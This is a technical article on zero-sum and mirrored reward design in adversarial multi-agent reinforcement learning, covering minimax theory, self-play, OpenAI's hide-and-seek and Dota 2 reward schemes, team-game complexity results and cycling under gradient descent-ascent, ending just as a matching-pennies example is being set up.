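# Zero-sum and mirrored rewards in adversarial multi-agent learning

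## Opposite rewards, equilibrium and self-play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, now usually a neural network, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward. Adversarial multi-agent learning puts two agents or teams with conflicting goals, such as the two players of a board game or a pursuer and an evader, in one environment. The designer has to choose the rewards for each side, and usually makes them zero-sum, which means they add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

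John von Neumann proved the central theorem about two-player zero-sum games in 1928. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) defined games that unfold over many steps. Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) recounts that Shapley also proved these games have an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought the model into reinforcement learning.

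### The Markov game

A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule and one reward function per player. All players act at once. The current state and the joint action (everyone's actions combined) determine the probability of each possible next state and each player's reward. Each player tries to maximise its expected return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. A Markov game with only one player is the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning, and one with only one state is a matrix game, a table of payoffs like the one for rock-paper-scissors.

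The zero-sum condition for two players is r₁ = −r₂ in every state and for every joint action. A single reward function then describes both players' rewards, and one player maximises what the other minimises. Littman tested this setting on a toy soccer match on a 4-by-5 grid, where a goal gave one player +1 and the other −1. Designers can also apply the condition to individual reward terms. A mirrored reward is a term that adds to one side's reward and subtracts the same amount from the other's, and a reward made up entirely of such terms is zero-sum.

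Teams can also have opposite rewards. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) defines a team zero-sum game by a single function u. Every member of the first team receives u and every member of the second receives −u, but each member still chooses its own action.

### Value, best response and exploitability

In a simple example, an attacker strikes one of two targets while a defender covers one of them. The attacker earns 3 points for striking the left target and 1 point for striking the right, but nothing if the target is covered. The defender loses whatever the attacker earns.

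| Attacker's reward | Defender covers left | Defender covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes left | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker strikes right | 1 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the attacker always strikes left, the defender covers left, whereupon the attacker does better on the right, and so on round. Stability needs chance. Let the attacker strike left with probability p. The attacker's average is then 1 − p if the defender covers left and 3p if the defender covers right. The lower of these two figures is highest where they meet, at p = 1/4, and there the attacker earns 3/4 whatever the defender does. Now let the defender cover left with probability q. Striking left earns 3(1 − q) and striking right earns q; these meet at q = 3/4, and the attacker again gets 3/4. So the attacker can secure 3/4, and the defender can hold the attacker to 3/4. (The attacker goes for the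 richer target only a quarter of the time, because the defender mostly guards it.)

Von Neumann's minimax theorem is the statement that these two figures always coincide. If A is the payoff table, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their actions, then

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy

for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The common number is the value of the game. It need not be zero, even in games that look fair. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed a value of about 0.67 for the first mover in a tic-tac-toe variant that hides each player's moves from the other, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

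A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing only its own policy. In the example, the equilibrium is p = 1/4, q = 3/4.

A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond the value of the game. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between the targets. The defender's best response is to always cover left, which holds the attacker to 1/2. The value of the game is 3/4, so the attacker's policy has an exploitability of 1/4. If the defender tosses a coin, an attacker who always strikes left earns 3/2, so the defender's policy has an exploitability of 3/4. Rudolph and colleagues score a pair of policies by averaging their exploitabilities over the two seats, which here gives (3/2 − 1/2)/2 = 1/2.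 A pair that scores zero is a Nash equilibrium, and a player who uses such a pair and takes each seat half the time cannot lose on average to any opponent.

The theorem fails for teams. Suppose a defender covers one of two targets, and two attackers who cannot communicate earn a point only if both strike the uncovered one. The most the attackers can guarantee themselves is an average of 1/4, which they get by each tossing a coin. Yet the defender cannot hold them below 1/2 with any fixed odds, since both attackers can learn to strike the less covered side. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) discusses the gap between these two figures, called the duality gap, as a general feature of such games. Equilibria still exist, but they can have different payoffs. If both attackers always strike left and the defender always covers left, for example, the attackers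 earn nothing and neither can do better by switching alone. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that if teammates can coordinate all their actions, the team acts as one player and the game has a value again. In the example, the attackers can then secure 1/2 by sharing a single coin toss.

### Strictly opposed without summing to zero

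Two rewards can be strictly opposed without being exact negatives of each other. Let the defender receive r₂ = −c·r₁ + d, where c is positive and d is any constant. Against any given attacker, the defender's expected reward is still highest exactly where the attacker's is lowest, so every best response and every equilibrium stays the same. With c = 2 and d = 5, the defender in the example earns 5, −1, 3 or 5 points. The two rewards never sum to zero, but the solution is still p = 1/4 and q = 3/4. In games of many steps, d must be added once per game, because a bonus of d at every step is worth more in a longer game and gives the defender a reason to stall.

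The converse also holds. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009) that if every change of strategies which helps one side hurts the other, the payoffs must have this form. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser proved it for a much wider class of games in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024), and they warn that the two sides' preferences must be opposed over randomised choices as well as single actions. The attacker and defender example shows why. If the defender loses only 1.5 points, instead of 3, when the left target falls, the two sides still rank the four outcomes in opposite order. But both sides prefer a strike on the left target when the defender covers it 60% of the time, worth 1.2 to the attacker and −0.6 to the defender, to a certain strike on an uncovered right target, worth 1 and −1.

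An extra term for one side can do more damage. Suppose the players are vehicles that crash if they meet at the same target, and the designer deducts 4 points from the defender for each crash. The reward is now partly mirrored, meaning that it has a mirrored core plus a term that only one side receives or that both share. The defender now does better to avoid the attacker, and the game has two equilibria in fixed choices. In one, the attacker takes the left target while the defender sits on the right; in the other, they swap. The attacker earns 3 in the first and 1 in the second, so the game no longer has a single value, and in both the defender leaves the attacked target undefended. A milder penalty of half a point leaves a single mixed equilibrium but lowers the attacker's probability of striking left from 1/4 to 1/6.

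Some one-sided terms are less disruptive. Suppose the attacker alone loses a point for the fuel needed to reach the left target. This penalty depends only on the attacker's choice. The equilibrium shifts (q falls to 1/2), but it is the same as in a zero-sum game where the defender gains the point the attacker loses. Game theorists call such games strategically zero-sum. According to *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022), several standard learning methods, given suitable learning rates, behave in these games exactly as they would in the corresponding zero-sum game. A crash penalty depends on what both sides do, and large ones like the one above fall outside this class.

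### Why designers choose opposite rewards

The most obvious advantage of zero-sum rewards is that designers only need a way to judge who won. In chess, the rules determine the winner, so no one has to specify what a good move looks like. The rewards are also easy to check, because if the two agents' logged rewards don't sum to zero, there is a bug. When wins are too rare to learn from, designers add shaped rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress, and they can mirror those too.

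Opposite rewards also rule out collusion. Adler and colleagues note that in a strictly competitive game every pair of strategies is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change helps one side without hurting the other. Two learners therefore cannot raise both their scores, for instance by taking turns letting each other score. With the crash penalty they can, because any arrangement that keeps the vehicles apart gives both of them a higher reward than a crash.

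A learner that trains against copies of itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, and the opposition gets harder as the learner improves. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes this as a natural curriculum. The equilibrium is also attractive because it protects against opponents nobody has met yet. Zhang, Yang and Başar, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), mention designers who use the zero-sum model with no real opponent, treating uncertainty about the environment as an adversary to get a policy that holds up in the worst case.

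### What the theorem leaves to training

The minimax theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists, but not that two learners will reach it. For a small table, learners are unnecessary because linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the equilibrium efficiently. Larger games have far too many policies to write down, and teams make the problem harder even in theory. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium with two players on each side is already as hard as finding one in games with arbitrary rewards, a problem for which no efficient general method is known. They offer this as an explanation for an earlier finding that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games.

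With one learner on each side, the main obstacle is non-stationarity, meaning that each learner's best strategy changes as the other learns. Suppose the defender currently covers left nine times in ten. Striking right then earns the attacker 0.9 on average and striking left 0.3, so training pushes the attacker to the right. The defender learns to cover right more often, and once it covers both sides equally, striking right earns 0.5 and striking left 1.5. The attacker's strategy is now out of date because it was learned against the defender's old one, and so is its critic, the estimate of expected reward against which training compares the actual reward. Convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume a stationary environment, so they don't apply here, as Zhang, Yang and Başar explain, although learners that ignore the problem sometimes do well in practice. Two learners may also cycle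 through the same strategies as each responds to the other, which happens even in the simplest matrix games.

The reward curve shows little of this. When two equal copies play a symmetric game, the average reward stays at zero whether both are improving or both are cycling through the same strategies. Exploitability would distinguish these cases, but computing it requires finding a true best response. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes it exactly for mid-sized games and uses head-to-head matches for large ones. Match results can be misleading when strategies are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C.

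For years, many researchers assumed that plain self-play fails in games with hidden information, and they built more elaborate methods on game-theoretic algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring exact exploitability in five games, over 7,000 training runs. They tried 50 random settings per game for each of seven algorithms, then retrained the best five settings with fresh random seeds. General-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in the direction that raises expected reward, matched or beat the game-theoretic ones. However, the policy-gradient methods were carefully tuned, with more randomness forced into the policy than is normal in single-agent work, and four of the five games were closely related, so the result does not justify expecting convergence everywhere. Performance also depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) compared plain self-play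 with versions designed to damp cycling, and in one board game, where plain self-play did not cycle, the plain version was the hardest to exploit.

### Self-play, opponent pools and scripted opponents

In self-play, a learner trains against a current or earlier copy of itself. When the two sides have different roles, as the attacker and defender do, two separate policies train against each other instead, and much of the literature also calls this self-play.

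A learner that trains only against its latest copy may forget how to beat older versions of itself. The common remedy is to draw opponents from an opponent pool, a store of frozen policies. Drawing uniformly wastes many games on weak opponents. Samvelyan describes a weighted alternative in which an opponent that the learner beats with probability x gets a weight such as (1 − x)ᵖ. With p = 2, an opponent that wins half its games against the learner is drawn 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth of them.

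A scripted opponent follows hand-written rules and does not learn. The environment is therefore stationary again, the single-agent theory applies, and the learner moves towards a best response to that one script. Littman's small soccer experiment shows the risk of training this way. He trained players with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and with minimax-Q, his own variant, which solves a small matrix game at every step and can learn to randomise. Players using each method trained once against an opponent that moved at random and once against another learner using the same method. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it, as a rough test of exploitability.

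| Share of games won | Against random | Against a hand-built policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against a learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against a learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

The first column doesn't separate these players. In the second, the Q-learner trained against another learner did best of the four, which Littman attributed to its luck in finding a perfect defence against that particular script. Neither Q-learner scored against its challenger, because Q-learning settles on fixed choices and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence. Minimax-Q came closer to the 50% that an equilibrium policy would secure, but had not reached it after a million training steps. In *A Retrospective for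 "Markov games that people play"*, Littman accepted the criticism that an uncooperative opponent may keep the learner in a small part of the game, so that the learner can play very badly once a new opponent takes it elsewhere. This criticism applies to learned opponents as much as to scripted ones.

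## Hide-and-seek and Dota 2: rewards for opposing teams

When teams compete, the designer has to divide rewards among teammates as well as set the teams' rewards against each other. OpenAI tried a simple method in hide-and-seek and a much more elaborate one in the video game Dota 2.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. At each step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker receives the opposite reward.

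The rewards are zero-sum between the teams but not across individual agents. With three hiders and one seeker, each hider receives +1 and the seeker receives −1 on a step when all the hiders are hidden, so the individual rewards sum to 2. This is harmless because each agent only tries to increase its own reward, which is always the negative of any opponent's.

Two rules are exceptions to the mirrored reward. For the first 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points, as much as a hider loses by being seen for ten steps. No opponent gains those points, so the reward is only partly mirrored. But the penalty depends mostly on where that one agent goes, so it gives the two teams little reason to cooperate. If Baker and colleagues had mirrored the penalty, driving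 an opponent out of the arena would have earned more reward than finding or evading one.

Nothing in the reward mentions boxes or ramps. The agents nevertheless learned to use them, in a sequence of strategies and counter-strategies:

| Team | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Hiders run away, seekers chase | From the start |
| Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
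| Seekers | Climb over the walls with a ramp | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before building | About 110 million |
| Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building | Later still |

Each strategy put new pressure on the other team to adapt. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Agents could surf because the simulator lets them move themselves even when their feet are off the ground, so an agent standing on a box and gripping it can carry the box along.

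Hiders also benefited from dividing the work, since they all receive the same reward. When defending against surfers, teams of two and three locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. But the reward curve did not reliably show what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing, probably because one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box.

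Opposing rewards pushed the teams to adapt, but the sequence of strategies also depended on varied games and a great deal of data. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less from game to game, fewer of the strategies appeared. In training runs with small batches of data, the agents never progressed to locking the ramps.

### Shaped rewards in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, the ancient. In hide-and-seek the agents receive a reward at every step once the seekers can move, but a game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions, and has one result. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the system that OpenAI trained for this game between June 2018 and April 2019.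 They added shaped rewards for things that human players generally consider good:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower (first to fourth tier) | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in the ancient's health (full bar) | 5 | Every hero on the team |
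| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Unlocking stronger troops ("megas") | 4 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Spending a unit of gold | 0.0006 | That hero |
| Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Change in health (full bar) | 2 | That hero |
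| Change in mana, the energy for spells (full bar) | 0.75 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Landing the final blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | That hero |
| Denying the enemy such a blow | 0.15 | That hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | That hero |

Killing an enemy hero earns a lot of gold and experience, so the −0.6 penalty for the kill only reduces the total reward.

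Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise dominate training. The reward for barracks starts at 6, more than the 5 for a win, but falls to about 1.3 (6 × 0.6³) after thirty minutes.

Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, a method that gives each state of the game a score and bases the agent's extra reward on changes in that score. Gains and later losses then cancel, so in theory the extra reward does not change which policy is best. They note that this guarantee doesn't apply to OpenAI Five. One reason is that a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even if it later loses the gold.

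In a smaller Dota 2 experiment, the system received no shaped rewards, only a reward for the result of the game. It learned more slowly, but it reached a skill rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written program rated about 100. On this scale, random play rates 0 and the version that beat the world champions rates 254. The system therefore didn't need shaping to learn to play reasonably well, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have reached the top level without it.

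### Team spirit and the enemies' average

If all five heroes share every reward equally, a hero's reward mostly reflects what its four teammates did, which makes its own mistakes hard to detect. If each hero keeps what it earns, it has little reason to help the others. Berner and colleagues blended the two schemes with a number τ between 0 and 1 that they call team spirit. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the average over its team is ρ̄, the blended reward is

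rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero keeps its own rewards, and when it is 1, all five receive the same reward. OpenAI Five began training at 0.3 and ended at 1.0. In short test runs, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start, but 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best late in training because the final goal is the team's success. A second full training run matched OpenAI Five's skill with τ no higher than 0.8, so complete sharing was not essential.

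To make the rewards zero-sum, they subtracted the average of the five enemies' rewards from each hero's reward. Let the heroes' blended rewards be a₁, …, a₅ on one team and b₁, …, b₅ on the other, with averages ā and b̄. After the subtraction, hero i on the first team has aᵢ − b̄ and hero j on the second has bⱼ − ā. The first team's total is

(a₁ + … + a₅) − 5b̄ = 5ā − 5b̄,

and the second team's total is 5b̄ − 5ā by the same argument. The ten rewards therefore sum to zero. This holds for any τ, because blending only moves reward between teammates and leaves their total unchanged. It does require teams of equal size. With n heroes against m, the total would be (n − m)(ā − b̄).

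Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other nine earn nothing. The final rewards depend on team spirit as follows:

| Team spirit | That hero | Each teammate | Each enemy | Sum over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Now suppose that all ten heroes earn 1 point, for instance because each has gathered about 167 gold early in the game. Every hero's final reward is 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction stops both teams from scoring well by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. A team gets a positive reward only if it gathers gold faster than the enemy, and keeping the enemy from gaining 100 gold raises the team's reward as much as gaining 100 gold itself.

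Ten rewards that sum to zero do not yet make a contest between two united teams. A hero's final reward can be rewritten as

(ā − b̄) + (1 − τ)(ρᵢ − ρ̄).

The team's lead, ā − b̄, is the same for all five teammates, and the enemies receive its negative. The other term measures how much more the hero earned than the team average. It sums to zero within the team, so teammates compete for it, for example over who collects the gold from a kill. This rivalry disappears only at τ = 1, when all teammates receive the same reward and all enemies receive its negative, as in hide-and-seek.

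### Current and past opponents

OpenAI Five learned by self-play. In 80% of its training games it played its current version, and in the other 20% an earlier version from an opponent pool. Berner and colleagues included old versions so that the agent would not forget how to play against a variety of opponents, a failure they call strategy collapse. (Opponent pools are also a common answer to non-transitive strategies.)

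They added the current policy to the pool every ten training iterations and gave each stored policy i a quality score qᵢ. They drew policy i with probability pᵢ, proportional to exp(qᵢ). When the current agent beat policy i, qᵢ fell by 0.01/(Npᵢ), where N is the size of the pool. Otherwise it stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each policy plays, so the score of a policy that plays half as often falls twice as much per defeat. Over many games, a policy's score therefore falls in proportion to the share of its games that it loses, and policies that can still win continue to be drawn.

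In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, with a restricted set of 17 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, it won about 99%. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams. This is strong evidence of skill against people, but it doesn't measure exploitability, because few of these teams had long to look for a weakness.

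### A shaped reward without a mirror

*Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) used a similar shaped reward but did not subtract the opponent's. μRTS is a small strategy game for research in which two players gather resources, build units and fight. The learner received 10 points for winning and −10 for losing, plus 1 for each resource it harvested, 1 for each worker, 0.2 for each building, 4 for each combat unit and 1 for each valid attack it ordered. Its opponents were existing programs that did not learn.

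Under these rules, a losing agent can score higher than a winning one. An agent that builds six combat units and loses scores 24 − 10 = 14 from these terms, while an agent that wins without building any scores 10. Discounting makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a win 500 steps ahead adds only about 0.07 to the current return, while a new combat unit adds 4 immediately.

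Agents from four training runs with different random seeds collected similar amounts of shaped reward, but their win-loss records could differ drastically. Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of issuing orders to units. With one, the agent earned much more shaped reward by harvesting more and building more barracks and combat units, but it won about as often as with the other. Training with the shaped reward still produced a strong player, since their best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 programs.

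Subtracting the opponent's earnings would remove the reward for both sides gathering peacefully, but a player who is ahead could still earn more by enlarging its lead instead of finishing the game. Huang and colleagues note that OpenAI Five's reward has this weakness too. A mirrored shaped reward is zero-sum, but the game it defines can still differ from the one the designer wants the agent to win.

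### One critic for two teams

Opposite rewards can also cause problems in the training software. OpenAI Five, the hide-and-seek agents and the μRTS agents all learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that relies on a critic. If V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s and R is the actual return, the advantage is A = R − V(s). PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

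Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Scalable Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in IsaacLab*, ran into the problem when they adapted software for cooperating robots to competition. They call their version HARL-A. The original had a single critic for all agents, which works when everyone receives the same reward. With opposite rewards, that critic has to fit +1 and −1 to the same state, and the best it can do is the average:

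V(s) ≈ ½(r + (−r)) = 0.

Peterson and colleagues report that the advantages then vanish too, leaving PPO with no useful signal for either team. This happens only if the software also averages the two teams' returns, as code written for a common reward might do. Otherwise, when V(s) is 0, the advantage equals the return, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

If each team keeps its own return, the learning signal remains but is noisier. Suppose a team wins nine games in ten from a certain position, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A good critic predicts 0.8 there. A win then has an advantage of 0.2 and a loss −1.8, which average out to zero, so an action gains probability only if it improves on the usual result. With a critic that always predicts 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, and in nine games out of ten PPO reinforces whatever the team did. These errors cancel over enough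 games, but they slow learning.

The collapse happens when the critic's input does not show whose return it should predict. Sharing a network is not a problem in itself. In hide-and-seek, hiders and seekers share one policy network, but each agent's observations include its own team. OpenAI Five computes its value estimate from observations that distinguish allies from enemies. With such inputs, a network can give opposite estimates for the two sides of the same position. If the reward is exactly zero-sum, a critic trained on one team's return is even enough for both, since the other team's value is its negative. That shortcut fails as soon as one team has a penalty of its own. (Some researchers who train language models in zero-sum games keep a separate baseline for each role for similar reasons.)

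Peterson and colleagues gave each team its own critic, trained only on that team's reward. They also released versions of their environments with a shared critic, so others can measure the effect of using separate critics.

They tried two training regimes. In one, they froze one team's policies for a fixed number of steps while the other team learned, then swapped. This gave the learning team an unchanging opponent and generally produced steadier learning curves. In the other regime, both teams learned at once, which also led to effective play. In a sumo contest between mixed teams of four-legged robots and wheeled rovers, for instance, rovers learned to pull a leg out from under the opposing four-legged robot, and four-legged robots learned to drag rovers out of the ring.

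The sumo reward shows how easily a zero-sum design can stop being zero-sum. A team gains a fixed amount κ when an opponent leaves the ring and loses κ when one of its own robots does. If both happen at the same moment, neither team receives anything. According to the published formula, each team loses κ when a match runs out of time, although Peterson and colleagues describe timeouts as giving no reward. Under the formula, two teams heading for a timeout would both do better by leaving the ring at the same moment.

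Peterson and colleagues mainly tested whether trained policies beat their own untrained versions, which they mostly did. This is a weak test, and the researchers list exploitability among the measures the framework still lacks.

### Why teams are harder in theory

Even with perfectly opposed rewards and a sound critic for each side, teams raise a difficulty that single players don't have. Take again the game in which two attackers who cannot communicate must both strike the uncovered target to score a point. Let the attackers strike left with probabilities x and y, and let the defender cover left with probability q. The attackers' expected score is

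u = xy(1 − q) + (1 − x)(1 − y)q.

Suppose the defender covers each target half the time. If both attackers always strike left, or both always strike right, they score 1/2 on average. If each tosses its own coin, they choose different targets half the time and average only 1/4. A single player who mixes two plans equally always scores the average of the two, but a team whose members randomise separately can score less than it would with either plan. This makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

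The dip can trap a learner. When both attackers toss coins, neither can change the score by altering only its own odds, so the gradient is zero. To change the score, both would have to alter their odds together. In practice, teammates can often do better, because they can coordinate on anything they all observe. The five heroes of OpenAI Five run copies of the same network on nearly identical observations, so they could use an unpredictable event in the game as a shared coin toss.

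Computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to find an equilibrium when teammates cannot coordinate their randomness. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* treats a team that faces one adversary, and proves that finding a very precise approximate equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called CLS, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. The proof of hardness needed large teams. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that two teammates are enough. For two full teams, the 2026 result of Anagnostides and colleagues completes the picture:

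| Sides | Difficulty of finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | Efficient, even for an exact solution |
| Team against one | CLS-complete: efficient at moderate precision, probably not at very high precision |
| Team against team | PPAD-complete: probably not efficient even at moderate precision |

PPAD is the complexity class that describes finding equilibria in games with arbitrary rewards, and CLS is a smaller class within it. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* that both a fixed-point argument and a local search that improves until it can't guarantee solutions to problems in CLS. They also show that finding an equilibrium stays in CLS with several adversaries if the game breaks down into pairwise interactions and the adversaries don't interact with each other. So the number of opponents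 alone does not make games between two full teams harder to solve.

"Moderate precision" is defined here in terms of ε, the most that any player could still gain by changing its own strategy. For a team against one adversary, *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* gives a method whose number of steps grows at most as 1/ε⁴. An error ten times smaller may therefore take 10,000 times as many steps, which still counts as efficient. Nobody expects an algorithm for this setting whose running time is polynomial in log(1/ε), which would need far fewer extra steps for each additional decimal place.

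In each round of this method, the adversary computes a best response to the team's current strategy, and each teammate takes a small gradient step against that response. A linear program then finds a mixed strategy for the adversary to pair with the team's strategy. The method cannot cycle because a smoothed version of the team's worst-case loss falls in every round until the players reach an approximate equilibrium. With one adversary, the worst case is easy to compute by checking the adversary's actions one at a time.

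*Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) extended this to games with many states, where the players do not know the rules in advance. Each player observes only the state and its own reward, and the players must take turns updating their policies. The number of samples needed to reach an approximate equilibrium is polynomial in 1/ε, the number of states and the sum of the players' action counts. For five teammates with ten actions each, that sum is 50, whereas there are 100,000 joint actions.

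Even with this guarantee, the team can end up in a bad equilibrium. In the game with two attackers, for example, the attackers get nothing in one equilibrium. The best equilibrium for a team is called the team-maxmin equilibrium, and finding it is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

For two full teams, no efficient algorithm can provide even the weaker guarantee unless P = PPAD, which most computer scientists doubt. In their 2025 paper, Anagnostides and colleagues studied symmetric games in which both sides follow the same learning rule, as in self-play. They showed that, under a similar assumption, no such rule can efficiently reach an equilibrium in every game with three players on each side. It is not known whether a coarser approximation, whose error stays fixed as the game grows, is also hard to find.

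These results concern the hardest games of each type, and no one has proved that Dota 2 or hide-and-seek is among them. Still, the results rule out a general guarantee that self-play between teams will find an equilibrium efficiently, however carefully the designer balances the rewards.

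## Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors: why opposed learners circle

Linear programming solves small zero-sum games directly, but learning the solution step by step is harder, even when each player has only two actions. If both players keep adjusting their policies in the direction that raises their own reward, they usually circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. A game in which each player controls a single number is enough to show why.

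### Gradient descent-ascent

Suppose one player chooses a number x, the other chooses a number y, and the first pays the second f(x, y) = xy. The first player wants f to be small and the second wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the payment alone.

In gradient descent-ascent, each player repeatedly takes a small step of size h in the direction that improves its own result fastest. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players move at once, their new numbers are

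x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the terms −2hxy and +2hxy cancel. Every step therefore leads away from the equilibrium, whatever the step size. With h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance itself grows about 1.64 times in 100 steps. Smaller steps only slow this down. A thousand steps of 0.01 cover the same ground and increase the distance by 5%.

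In the limit of infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance then changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the path is a circle. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain that the path spirals outward when steps are finite because each step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends slightly outside it.

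The players can also take turns, so that y responds to the new x:

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx′.

Now x² + y² − hxy stays constant from round to round, which confines the players to an ellipse for any h below 2. With h = 0.1, the ellipse is almost a circle, and the players' distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%. They no longer spiral outwards, but they never reach the equilibrium. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved both the outward spiral and the bounded path in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*.

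Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, match this motion term by term to that of a weight on a frictionless spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the weight's position, the other's to its momentum, and the squared distance from the equilibrium to the energy. The energy is conserved, so the weight never comes to rest. Hamiltonian systems are the general class of such energy-conserving systems. Simultaneous steps correspond to the crudest way of simulating a spring on a computer, which adds a little energy at every step. Alternating steps correspond to the leapfrog method, which physicists use because it keeps the energy nearly constant.

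Momentum, a standard way to speed up neural network training, makes each step continue part of the previous one. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, proved that simultaneous steps with momentum never converge in games of this kind. Alternating steps can converge, but only if at least one player uses negative momentum, which undoes part of the previous step.

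### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins agree and loses one if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's average reward is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 4(p − ½)(q − ½).

This is the xy game again, now centred on the equilibrium p = q = ½. Because of the factor 4, a step size of 0.1 has the same effect as h = 0.4 above. The table starts with the matcher at 60% heads and the opponent at 50%, and lists the matcher's percentage first.

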